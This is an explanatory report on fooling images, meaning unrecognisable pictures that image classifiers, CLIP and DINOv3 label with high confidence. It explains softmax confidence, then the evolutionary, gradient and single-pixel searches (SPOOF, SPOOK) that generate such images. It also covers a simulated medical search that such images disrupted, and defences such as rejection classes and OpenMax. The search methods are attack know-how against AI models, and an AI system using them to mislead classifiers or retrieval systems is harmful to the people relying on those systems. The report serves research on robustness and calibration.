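# What confident labels on unrecognisable images show about how vision networks generalise

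## What does it mean for a network to label an unrecognisable image with confidence?

A fooling image is an image that people cannot recognise as any object but that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into named categories, labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune coined the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) for pictures of static and abstract patterns that a well-known classifier gave labels such as "lion" or "starfish", often with 99% confidence or more. Gupta, Adami and Dolson have since produced such images for newer networks in *SPOOF* (2025). The classifier in the 2014 study was close to the best of its day on ordinary photographs, and Nguyen and colleagues took the mismatch as a reason to doubt how well such networks generalise, that is, cope with images unlike the ones they learned from. Whether that doubt is justified depends first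 on what the 99% is a percentage of.

### From pixels to a percentage

Classifiers of this kind are neural networks, which process an image through layers of simple arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a non-linear rule to them (commonly one that replaces negative results with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. In a convolutional network, the type in the 2014 study, many of the layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A filter's output is highest where the patch beneath it matches the filter's pattern. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many passes through a collection of labelled pictures, so that the correct labels get higher probabilities.

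Each layer of the network has its own representation of an image, which is the pattern of activity the image produces there. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) summarises earlier research as suggesting that features in early layers are generic, that those in later layers specialise in telling apart the training classes, and that information that doesn't help with this is probably lost along the way.

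The last layer turns the final representation into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a tutorial, describes this step as an affine map, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation plus a constant. Images with the same final representation therefore always get the same label, but images with different representations can too. A representation can hold information about an image that has almost no effect on the label, so the label is an incomplete guide to what the network represents.

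A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, adds up the results, and divides each result by the total. The outputs are positive and sum to one. Confidence is the probability assigned to a label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it more narrowly as the largest of these probabilities, but the two definitions give the same number for any label above 50%.

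An example shows what a very high confidence requires. Take a network with 1,000 classes, and suppose that some image gives 999 of them a logit of 0 and the remaining class a logit of z. Each of the 999 contributes e⁰ = 1 to the total, so the remaining class gets

$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + 999}$$

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one class a score of z and every other class a score of 0, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities. If z is also 0, the class gets an equal share, 0.1%. Its probability reaches 50% when z is about 6.9 and 99% when z is about 11.5. For 99.99%, e^z has to equal 9,999 × 999, or about 9.99 million, so z has to be about 16.1. With only ten classes, a z of about 11.4 is enough for 99.99%.

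Because softmax uses an exponential, a small change in a logit can change the confidence a great deal. Adding 2 to the lead of 6.9 raises the confidence from 50% to 88%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this sensitivity as a reason why softmax so often produces high confidences and rarely spreads probability evenly over the classes. Training also raises confidence. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, and it keeps falling as that label's lead grows. Guo and colleagues note that training can therefore go on raising confidence after the network already gets nearly every training picture right.

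The confidence softmax gives a class depends only on how far that class's logit is above the others. Subtracting 20 from every logit in the example divides every exponential in the formula by the same factor, which cancels. A class at 16.1 gets 99.99% when the others are at 0, and so does a class at −3.9 when the others are at −20. No term in the formula compares the image with the training images, so softmax does not measure how much the image resembles them.

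Pearce and colleagues describe this using two kinds of uncertainty. A network that has learned handwritten digits may receive a figure halfway between a 1 and a 7, or a picture of a shirt. In the first case, two classes overlap, and a softmax layer can learn to split the probability between them. In the second, the network hasn't learned how to treat the input, and a softmax layer alone does not lower its confidence for that reason. The layers before it might turn unfamiliar images into small or evenly matched logits, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

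A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues define this as an average: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The average is taken over a population of images the tester chooses, normally one like the training set. A network could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still label static with 99.99% confidence, provided static almost never appears in that population.

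### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Most experiments on fooling images use networks trained on either MNIST or ImageNet. MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and "an ImageNet network" usually means one trained on the roughly 1.3 million training pictures from its yearly competition. The organisers collected the competition's photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and human annotators labelled each with one of 1,000 object categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

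The training distribution is the population of images from which a training set came. For ImageNet this is, roughly, the photographs that people post online and that a search engine returns for the name of an object. Most of its starfish are presumably orange or red and lie on sand or in water, and hardly any are line drawings. The standard test photographs come from the same population, so a high test score is evidence of how well a network labels new images from that population. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the assumption that all future inputs will come from this population the closed-set assumption, and notes that in practice a network can receive any kind of input.

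An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would almost never produce. Static and a charcoal drawing of a lion are both out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet. The network can label the drawing correctly or incorrectly, but none of its available labels is correct for static.

Drawings are an example of a natural shift, a change to real, recognisable images that a network did not see in training. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses "natural" only for test sets of unmodified images. In synthetic shifts, by contrast, researchers alter existing pictures, for example by adding noise or blur. The paper also uses only test sets whose labels people have checked thoroughly, so an ideal classifier should do about as well on the shifted set as on the standard one. A large gap is therefore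 evidence of a weakness in the network rather than a problem with the pictures.

Accuracy can fall sharply under natural shifts. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a standard convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with 500 photographs per class, correctly labelled 77.1% of ordinary validation photographs. It scored 66.1% on new photographs gathered later to replicate the ImageNet test set, 30.8% on cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions (which covered only 19 of its classes), and 21.1% on sketches. The training set is small by current standards, so these figures illustrate natural shift rather than the state of the art. Sketches are especially relevant here because, as *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) points out, they remove most colour and texture but preserve the object's shape.

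Fooling images are easy to confuse with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a real image, too small for people to notice, that change the network's label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered these by starting from a correctly classified picture and searching for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choice. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich", and they had to magnify the changes tenfold to make them visible in print. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use a formal definition in which a perturbation δ of an image x is adversarial if the top label for x + δ differs from the correct one and the size of δ stays below a fixed limit. A common limit for small colour images is 8/255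 of the brightness range for each pixel value.

An adversarially perturbed photograph of a school bus still looks like a school bus, so the label "ostrich" is plainly a mistake. A fooling image labelled "school bus" has no bus in it. Gupta and colleagues regard this as in some respects the more severe failure, since the network gives confident labels to images that rarely contain anything relevant to the class. It is also a different kind of failure, because the network's confidence is wrong whichever label it gives, and one cannot compute its accuracy on fooling images as one can on perturbed photographs or sketches.

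Both phenomena concern what may be called a confident region, the set of all images to which a network gives a particular label with confidence above a chosen threshold. Salvatore and colleagues call it the perceptual manifold and usually set the threshold at 0.9. A good network's region for "lion" contains many photographs of lions, but it also contains fooling images.

### The inference in three steps

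The doubt about generalisation can be stated as the following argument, in which "object structure" means an object's overall shape and the arrangement of its parts, as distinct from its colours, textures and individual parts.

1. The network is confident on an image with no visible object.
2. So what it uses to recognise the class is not object structure.
3. So its success on test photographs will not carry over to other kinds of images.

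Nguyen and colleagues include every step of this argument, though they don't present the steps as a chain and they word them more cautiously than this report does. They write that their results "suggest" that networks learn low- and middle-level features rather than "the global structure of objects", and that the results raise questions about the networks' "true generalization capabilities" and their performance on other types of images.

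In the same month, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy drew a similar lesson from adversarial perturbations in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" and have instead built a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that are improbable under the data distribution. This is close to step 2 but does not go as far as step 3, because a classifier that works on naturally occurring data might also work on many natural pictures of new kinds.

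Step 1 is an observation, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that people see no object in the image, which may depend on whether they know the label. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and that people who know the label can often begin to see where it came from. The second is that a softmax output of 99.99% means the network is confident in a sense that bears on how it recognises things. Step 1 most directly supports the claim that the network's confidence is unreliable on images unlike those it was trained on.

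Step 2 adds the claim that the network lacks a representation of object structure. This depends on two assumptions. The first is that whatever produces the label on the strange image also produces it on a photograph of a real starfish. The second is that if the network used structure, it would require it for a high score, so other features could not make up for its absence. Nguyen and colleagues rely on a version of the second assumption when they argue that a network which had properly learned global structure should give lower confidence to an image with many pairs of fox ears. Even if both assumptions hold, it follows only that the network does not use structure for its label, and it could still represent structure.

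Step 3 is the prediction that the network will do badly on new kinds of real images (natural shifts). It assumes that these images lack or rearrange the cues the network uses in place of structure, as sketches lack colour and texture, and that structure would have carried over to them. Of the three claims, this one matters most in practice, but the fooling images support it least directly, because none of them shows a real object in an unfamiliar style.

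The claims are logically separate. A network could represent shape very well and still have to divide its probability among 1,000 classes when the input is static. Another could spread its probability almost evenly across the classes when given static, and then fail on sketches. The claims also need different evidence. Testing the claim about confidence takes unfamiliar inputs and a record of the output probabilities. The claim about representation can be tested either by examining the network's internal activity or by using images in which shape and texture point to different classes. Testing the claim about natural shifts requires labelled pictures of a new kind and a count of the errors.

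## How are such images made, and are current networks still fooled?

Nguyen and colleagues made their images with programs that repeatedly changed a picture and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence in some class. They ran these searches against two publicly available networks. One was a close copy of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that had become a standard reference for ImageNet. The copy's first-choice label was wrong for 42.6% of ordinary test photographs, which was respectable in 2014 for a choice among 1,000 categories but would be poor now. The other was LeNet, a much smaller network for MNIST digits, with an error rate of 0.94%.

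### Evolution with a classifier as the judge

Most of the searches used an evolutionary algorithm, a method that keeps a pool of candidates, makes randomly altered copies of them, and replaces worse candidates with better ones. Here the candidates were images, and an image's score was the network's confidence in a class. The particular algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one slot per class, so 1,000 slots for ImageNet. Each slot holds the image with the highest confidence so far for that class. The program repeats four steps:

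1. Pick an image at random from the archive.
2. Make a randomly altered copy.
3. Run the copy through the network and read off its confidence for every class.
4. Wherever the copy beats the image in a slot, put the copy there instead.

Step 4 checks every class, so an image that has been improving as one kind of lizard can take over the slot for another. Within a single run, the winning images for three kinds of lizard looked much alike, as did those for three breeds of toy dog. Separate runs produced different-looking winners for the same classes. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images for one class at a time and report that this did not affect their results.

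The effect of a random mutation depends on how the program stores the image. Direct encoding stores each pixel value separately, which takes 784 grey values for an MNIST image and 196,608 numbers for an ImageNet image (three for each of 256 by 256 pixels). The search starts from random noise. At first, each number has a 10% chance of changing in a given mutation, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Each pixel changes independently of its neighbours, so the resulting images look like static.

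CPPN encoding instead stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that generates the picture. The CPPN takes the position of a pixel, (x, y), and returns a colour, and the program runs it once for each pixel. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine or a Gaussian (a bell curve). A Gaussian has equal values at equal distances from its centre, so passing x through one makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, while passing y through a sine makes it repeat from top to bottom. Mutations change the CPPN's weights, functions and wiring, so a single mutation can alter the whole picture.

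CPPNs can also produce recognisable images. Users of PicBreeder, a website where people breed CPPN images by picking the ones they like, had made pictures of objects and named them. The ImageNet network's top label for these pictures was often related to the name the breeder had chosen.

### The scores

On MNIST, each run of direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to find, for every digit, an image that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked nothing like handwriting. CPPN encoding reached the same confidence in a few generations, and its images were more regular. Those for 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

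Nguyen and colleagues suspected that networks trained on MNIST were easy to fool because, with so few training images, they might overfit, or learn accidents of the training set. They tested this with the much larger ImageNet dataset, where direct encoding did much worse. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although for 45 classes the search found static that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence. The mutation schedule may be part of the reason direct encoding did worse. If the program followed the schedule to the end, an average mutation changed about 19 of an image's 196,608 numbers after 10,000 generations and fewer than one after 15,000, so the last quarter of a run could hardly have improved the images.

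Images evolved with the CPPN encoding reached a median confidence of 88.11% in only 5,000 generations, and many scored 99.99% or more. The same network's median confidence on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs was 60.3%, with 86.7% on those it labelled correctly and 33.7% on the rest. A typical evolved image therefore scored about as high as a photograph the network labels correctly. The 99.99% figure quoted in accounts of the study is typical for MNIST but is the upper end of the range for ImageNet.

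Using several networks together did not prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of three networks with different designs and evolved images to raise that average. After 4,000 generations, it had reached 90% or more for 231 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%. Some images also fooled networks that were not used to evolve them.

### Gradient ascent, and why the search matters

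Evolution needs only the network's outputs. Gradient ascent on the image, the third method in the 2014 study, needs its weights as well. It uses backpropagation, the calculation by which training adjusts weights, to work out how a tiny change in each pixel would change the score of the target class. It then moves all the pixels at once in the direction that raises the score. Salvatore and colleagues, who use the same method, write a step towards class c as

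$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \, \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

where x_t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. After each step they clip any pixel value that has left the permitted range.

Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus a trace of noise and produced images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence, though most were unrecognisable. They then added regularisation, which is a set of extra rules that push the image towards a preferred form. Shrinking the image slightly towards the average at every step made it more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With slower steps and stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, but some of the pictures were clearer.

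*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) searches for images that score highly on CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. It builds each picture as a sum of layers at different resolutions and adjusts all the layers together, rather than adjusting pixels directly. This suppresses fine-grained noise and steers the search towards natural-looking images. Later searches found noise that CLIP models also score highly, so whether a picture comes out recognisable depends partly on where the search starts and how it can change the image.

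### What the authors had expected

Nguyen and colleagues list several results they could have got instead. Evolution might have produced nearly the same image for every class, since earlier work on adversarial perturbations had shown that invisible changes can switch a label, but the images were very diverse. The search might have stalled in a local optimum, an image that no small change improves. The network might have given unrecognisable images low confidence for all classes. Or the images might have been recognisable, as PicBreeder suggested they could be. The researchers "had hoped the resultant images would be recognizable."

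That history counts in the study's favour, since nobody tuned the evolutionary searches to fool the network. But the searches didn't favour recognisable images either, because they scored each image only by the network's confidence.

CPPN-encoded images scored noticeably low in one band of classes, 157 to 286. These are dogs and cats, which ImageNet divides much more finely than cars. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have seen so many dogs and cats that it overfits less on them and is harder to fool, in which case larger training sets should help. Or the scores may be low because softmax makes similar classes compete. An image that scores highly as a Japanese spaniel will probably score highly as a Blenheim spaniel too, so neither class can get a high confidence. If this is right, networks trained on more classes should be harder to fool.

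To get 99% against a single rival, a class needs a logit about 4.6 higher, because ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Against nine equally matched rivals, it needs a lead of about 6.8 over each of them, but a vaguely dog-like pattern raises all ten logits together. Adding up the confidence over all the dog classes could separate the two explanations. If an image gets 10% for each of ten breeds, the network is still putting all its confidence on dogs, and only the competition between breeds keeps the individual scores low. A low total would favour the first explanation.

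### How few pixels are enough?

In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) pointed out that the 2014 images still had some features of the objects they were labelled as. The "baseball" had stitching, and the "armadillo" had a pattern like the animal's shell. They therefore tried images of a single colour with a few altered pixels, and used another evolutionary method to choose the pixels' positions and colours. Their main target was VGG16, a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The network gave an entirely black image a 0% probability of being a plane, which rose to 99% after the search had altered five pixels.

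The background colour mattered a good deal. Altering five pixels on a black background was enough for an average score of 99% in all ten classes, but on a blue background the score for "car" stayed at 0% even with 125 altered pixels. Kumano and colleagues attribute such failures to the search, because a gradient-based method did find blue images that VGG16 labelled "car".

A classifier that uses only weighted sums shows why a few pixels can be enough. Suppose it has two classes, pixel values run from 0 (black) to R, and δ_i is the weight of pixel i for the first class minus its weight for the second. In an all-black image every pixel contributes zero, so the logits are equal. Setting the k pixels with the largest positive δ_i to R gives the first class a confidence of at least M if

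$$R \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} \delta_i \;\ge\; \ln\frac{M}{1-M}$$

For a confidence of 90%, the right-hand side is about 2.2. With R = 255, the k differences need to add up to only about 0.009. Kumano and colleagues prove this for the linear case and give a similar condition for a network with one hidden layer. Their evidence for deep networks is experimental.

On ImageNet, where five pixels make up about 0.01% of an image, hardly any of the five-pixel images fooled ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The dog and cat classes were again among the least successful. Kumano and colleagues suggest the same softmax competition as the cause. They also ran a shorter search than on CIFAR-10 to save computing time. One much longer search produced a grey image with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence.

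### The searches on newer networks

In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues repeated both of the 2014 evolutionary searches on three networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and repeatedly combines information from all the patches at once, instead of sliding filters across the image as the other two do.

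They also introduced a simpler search, called SPOOF. It starts from a black image and picks one pixel and one of its three colour channels at random. It gives that channel a random value and runs the image through the network. It keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises and undoes it otherwise. SPOOF has no population and uses no gradients.

The amount of computing such a search takes depends on the number of queries, meaning images run through the network. The original settings use about 8,000 queries per class for direct encoding and 2,000 for CPPN encoding. Gupta and colleagues also ran both encodings with 50,000, the number SPOOF used. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes, in per cent.

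| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding, original | 8,000 | 25.89 | 28.67 | 95.08 |
| Direct encoding, extended | 50,000 | 99.91 | 79.51 | 99.49 |
| CPPN encoding, original | 2,000 | 90.81 | 51.62 | 79.48 |
| CPPN encoding, extended | 50,000 | 99.15 | 81.82 | 92.41 |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85 | 98.02 | 99.61 |

The AlexNet results under the original settings are close to those of 2014, so the finding replicates. Surprisingly, direct encoding (top row), which had done poorly against AlexNet, reached 95.08% on ViT-B/16, a newer and far more accurate network, and succeeded for all 1,000 classes. SPOOF exceeded a median of 95% on that network after about 13,700 queries.

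The second row shows why a low score from a failed search, such as the 2014 figure of 21.59%, is weak evidence that a network resists fooling. With about six times as many queries, direct encoding raised AlexNet's confidence from 25.89% to 99.91%, so the first search had stopped too early to find the static that AlexNet labels confidently. Similarly, ResNet-50 looks fairly resistant to CPPN images, yet SPOOF reached a median confidence of 98.02% on it.

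SPOOF changed 2.35% of the pixels for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16, so the final images are almost entirely black. Black starting images worked best, followed by white and then random noise. The whole AlexNet run took about 12 minutes on a modern graphics processor, compared with roughly 74 hours for the extended CPPN search. Retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images did not stop SPOOF.

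SPOOF's mean confidence was 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, well below the medians, because some classes kept low scores. It failed for about one class in nine on AlexNet and for none on ViT-B/16, where its mean confidence was 99.41%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ViT-B/16 is the easiest of the three networks to fool. The table supports this for searches that change individual pixels, but AlexNet got higher scores under CPPN encoding. The comparison also can't show whether the transformer design is responsible, because the networks differ in training as well as architecture and only one of them is a transformer.

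### What a search can establish

Every score in the table belongs to an image found by searching for high scores. SPOOF tried 50,000 altered images for each class, and the original CPPN settings require running two million images through the network to fill 1,000 slots. The results show that unrecognisable images with confident labels exist for nearly every ImageNet class and that a simple program can find them, but they don't measure how often a network would be confident about a strange image that nobody had selected for its score.

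In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) adapted the pixel search to start from a white image and called the new version SPOOK. As a control, they made a second image for each finished one, altering the same number of values but choosing the places and values at random. These random images stayed near chance, so the effect comes from which specks the search keeps, not from specks on a blank background in general.

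Confident labels can occur without a search, though. Before altering any pixels, Kumano and colleagues found that VGG16 labelled a plain red image "plane" with 97% confidence.

### Models that match images with text or with other images

SPOOK targeted models other than ordinary classifiers, including CLIP, which turns an image and a caption into two vectors (lists of numbers) and compares them by cosine similarity. This is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To label a picture, a user can compare it with 1,000 captions such as "a photo of a starfish" and choose the closest. The similarity is a raw score, not a probability, so these results can't be compared directly with the softmax confidences.

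With 50,000 queries per target, SPOOK made the intended ImageNet caption the closest of the 1,000 in 94.1% of cases, while changing about 0.3% of the colour values. The average similarity between these images and their target captions was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs and their captions. SPOOK also fooled DINOv3, a 2025 model that learns from images without text. Each target was the average vector of 50 photographs of a class, and SPOOK's images were closest to the intended class's average in 85.8% of cases. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also gradually blended the nearly blank images into real photographs of the same class. The similarity often fell sharply before it recovered, which suggests that the two kinds of image reach high scores in different ways.

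Salvatore and colleagues made images by gradient ascent, starting from random noise. For CLIP, they set a threshold of 0.6 for the similarity score between image and caption, about twice what a photograph and a simple caption usually get, and reached it with images that still looked like noise. They also reached it for a caption of random letters, which has no correct image. They ran the search on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers as well, many of them trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, and exceeded 90% confidence in 178 of the 180 combinations of network and class. Some images for the most robust networks were recognisable, so not all of these count as fooling images.

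A single image can also match many captions at once. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used gradients to produce one unrecognisable image for 25 ImageNet classes. It scored higher with CLIP than 99.92% of the validation photographs of those classes. Two later models of the same general kind, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable, but the searches for images to fool them started from a real picture and stayed close to it. The resulting images still resemble photographs, so they don't show how these two models respond to unrecognisable ones.

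### What remains untested

The evidence on softmax confidence on ImageNet comes mainly from older networks: AlexNet (2012), ResNet-50 (2015) and ViT-B/16 (2020). DINOv3 is much more recent, but SPOOK measured only its similarity scores. None of these studies searched for images that fool an ImageNet classifier built on DINOv3 or a comparable model, so it's unclear how confident the best current classifiers would be on such images.

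There is even less evidence on whether such images fool multimodal language models, which take a picture and answer in free text. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues used one, Qwen3-VL-8B, in a simulated medical image search. Nearly blank images crowded out the real X-rays in the search results, and Qwen could not complete its task with those results. But the images were made to target a separate medical version of CLIP, so the experiment doesn't show whether such images could fool Qwen directly. A direct test would need a different score, such as the probability that the model's answer is "lion". It would also have to allow for answers that no ImageNet classifier can give, such as that the picture is blank.

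## Are the labels forced by the lack of a "none of these" answer?

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 labels, and none of them means "something else". One label always gets the highest probability, so even static gets a label. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) argues that fooling images occur because this closed list forces a network to pick a known class for any input. On this forced-choice account, the label "starfish" on an abstract pattern is weak evidence about how the network recognises real starfish.

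The lack of a "none of these" answer explains why the network gives a label, but not why the label has a confidence of 99%. A network could instead give each of the 1,000 classes 0.1%. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes training losses that push networks in that direction by making the probabilities more even on unknown inputs. Bendale and Boult recognised that a simple threshold would catch unknown inputs if they got a low probability for every class, and that fooling images strongly suggest it won't. The problem isn't limited to softmax, since networks with a separate yes-or-no output for each class still classify noise as digits.

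A better version of the account is that training never penalises a network for high confidence on an image that belongs to none of the classes, because every training photograph belongs to one. If so, adding a "none of these" class with suitable examples should stop the network from giving such images confident labels from the other classes.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

An extra class with logit z₀ adds one term to the bottom of the softmax formula:

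$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If an image has a logit of 16.1 for "starfish" and 0 for the other 999 classes, "starfish" gets a probability of 99.99%. Adding a "none of these" class with a logit of 0 makes practically no difference. The logit of that class would have to reach about 20.7 to bring "starfish" down to 1%. The extra class therefore helps only if training raises its logit on images that fit none of the other classes.

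In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues added a "none of these" class to the 1,000 ImageNet classes and filled it with 9,000 CPPN images evolved to fool their first network. They trained a second network on the enlarged collection, then evolved new CPPN images to fool it. Its median confidence in the new images was 11.7%, down from 88.1% for the first network. Both networks got 42.6% of the ordinary validation photographs wrong. The new class had about seven times as many images as a normal one, and without that imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling.

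The second network had learned to recognise the style of CPPN images rather than the absence of an object, so this result supports the forced-choice account less than it appears to. When Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 of them in the new class, although it had never seen pictures like them. The training examples may have encouraged this, since they included images from the first generation of each search, before selection had had much effect, as well as from the last. The experiment also doesn't show whether static would still have fooled the second network, which faced only new CPPN images.

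Adding a "none of these" class did not solve the problem on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues made a series of 15 networks, the original and 14 successors, and trained each successor to assign images that had fooled the earlier networks to an eleventh class. They began with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 each time, until these made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence on newly evolved images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it was above 97% for all the others and 99.15% for the last. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. This fits the PicBreeder result, since a rejection class works where the rejected images have a recognisable style.

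Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 on three networks. For each search method, they added a class of 12,000 fooling images (10,000 for training and 2,000 for validation), retrained the networks, and ran the same kind of search again. The table gives the median confidence, in per cent, before and after retraining.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN encoding, original settings | 90.81 → 83.97 | 51.62 → 60.05 | 79.48 → 75.42 |
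| Direct encoding, extended settings | 99.91 → 99.72 | 79.51 → 2.60 | 99.49 → 99.95 |
| SPOOF | 96.85 → 97.24 | 98.02 → 99.72 | 99.61 → 99.99 |

Retraining stopped only one search, direct encoding on ResNet-50. Even there the mean was 16.06%, so some classes still scored well above the median. The SPOOF row slightly overstates retraining's failure, because SPOOF had 150,000 queries per class against the retrained networks but only 50,000 before retraining.

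The median for AlexNet on CPPN images fell by 76 points in the 2014 study and by 7 in the 2025 study, but the two tested different things. Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole network, while Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer and kept all the earlier weights fixed. With those weights fixed, the new class's logit is a weighted sum of features the network already had, so it can be high for fooling images only if those features already separate them from photographs. The contrast suggests that the 2014 network developed new features for spotting CPPN images, though the studies differ in other details too. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers "no meaningful resilience", which is broader than their experiment supports. Neither study retrained a whole ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16.

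### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult took another route, a replacement for softmax called OpenMax that needs no fooling images for training. It works on the network's logits:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training photographs that the network labels correctly. For "hammerhead shark", this gives a typical list of 1,000 logits.
2. Measure how far each of those photographs lies from the average, and fit a statistical curve to the 20 largest distances. The curve gives the probability that an image at a given distance is an outlier.
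3. For a new image, compare its logits with the averages for its ten highest-scoring classes. Move a share r_j of each of these logits to a new "unknown" class, with a larger share for a larger distance.
4. Apply softmax to the 1,001 results. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\hat z_j = (1 - r_j)\, z_j, \qquad \hat z_0 = \sum_j r_j z_j$$

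The method relies on real photographs raising the logits of related classes together. A hammerhead photograph, for example, also scores fairly high for other sharks and for whales. A search for an image with high "hammerhead" confidence need not preserve this pattern, and lowering the other logits even raises that confidence.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 80,000 images: the 50,000 validation photographs, 15,000 of the 2014 fooling images, and 15,000 photographs of objects from categories the network had not learned. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network, and 3,450 more than softmax with the best confidence threshold. It was better at rejecting fooling images than real objects of unknown kinds, such as a subway train that it labelled "streetcar" with 64% probability. It also rejected some good photographs, including one of a mushroom that softmax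 had labelled correctly with 99.91% probability.

So the logits of many fooling images differ from those of real photographs, and softmax discards the difference. This supports the claim that confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar images, but it weakens any inference from that confidence to what the network represents, since a better way of interpreting the same logits gives a different answer. However, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, found that although OpenMax labelled both static and patterned images unknown, it accepted most altered versions as known objects when the search targeted OpenMax itself.

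### Models that answer in words

Multimodal language models, also called vision-language models, can reply that an image shows only static. If the closed list of labels were the main problem, they should do so reliably.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, wrote multiple-choice questions about photographs, always with "None of the above" as an option, then replaced the photographs with random noise. The 20 open models they tested chose "None of the above" 54.14% of the time on average, ranging from 12.74% for VILA1.5 to 90.52% for Qwen2.5-VL. Even Qwen2.5-VL answered "Grey" when asked the colour of the sky. Telling the models to rely strictly on visual evidence raised the average to 66.45% but cut one model's rate from 71.04% to 5.69%. They did not run the noise test on the proprietary models in their study.

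With the real photographs, "None of the above" was the right answer to about one question in seven. The best models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash, chose it for only about half of these. On a smaller sample, people chose it for 67.5% of such questions, and no model chose it for more than 52.5%. Telling the open models to be cautious made them choose it more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make them better at telling the two cases apart. Newer models have a similar weakness. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used photographs with an essential part of an object removed and asked whether the part was visible. Nine deployed models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered "not visible" for 39.6% to 70.1% of the images, compared with 97.6% for people.

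Plain colour is an even simpler test than noise. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed models 400 patches of a single colour and asked them to choose between human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. The answers depended largely on how the question was worded. When it described the first four options as kinds of face and "other" as "none of the above", Qwen2-VL (a small model with 2 billion parameters) called every patch human, while LLaVA-1.5 called none human. When it gave only the bare names, Qwen2-VL called none human and LLaVA-1.5 called 12% human. When it hinted that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, both models called every patch human.

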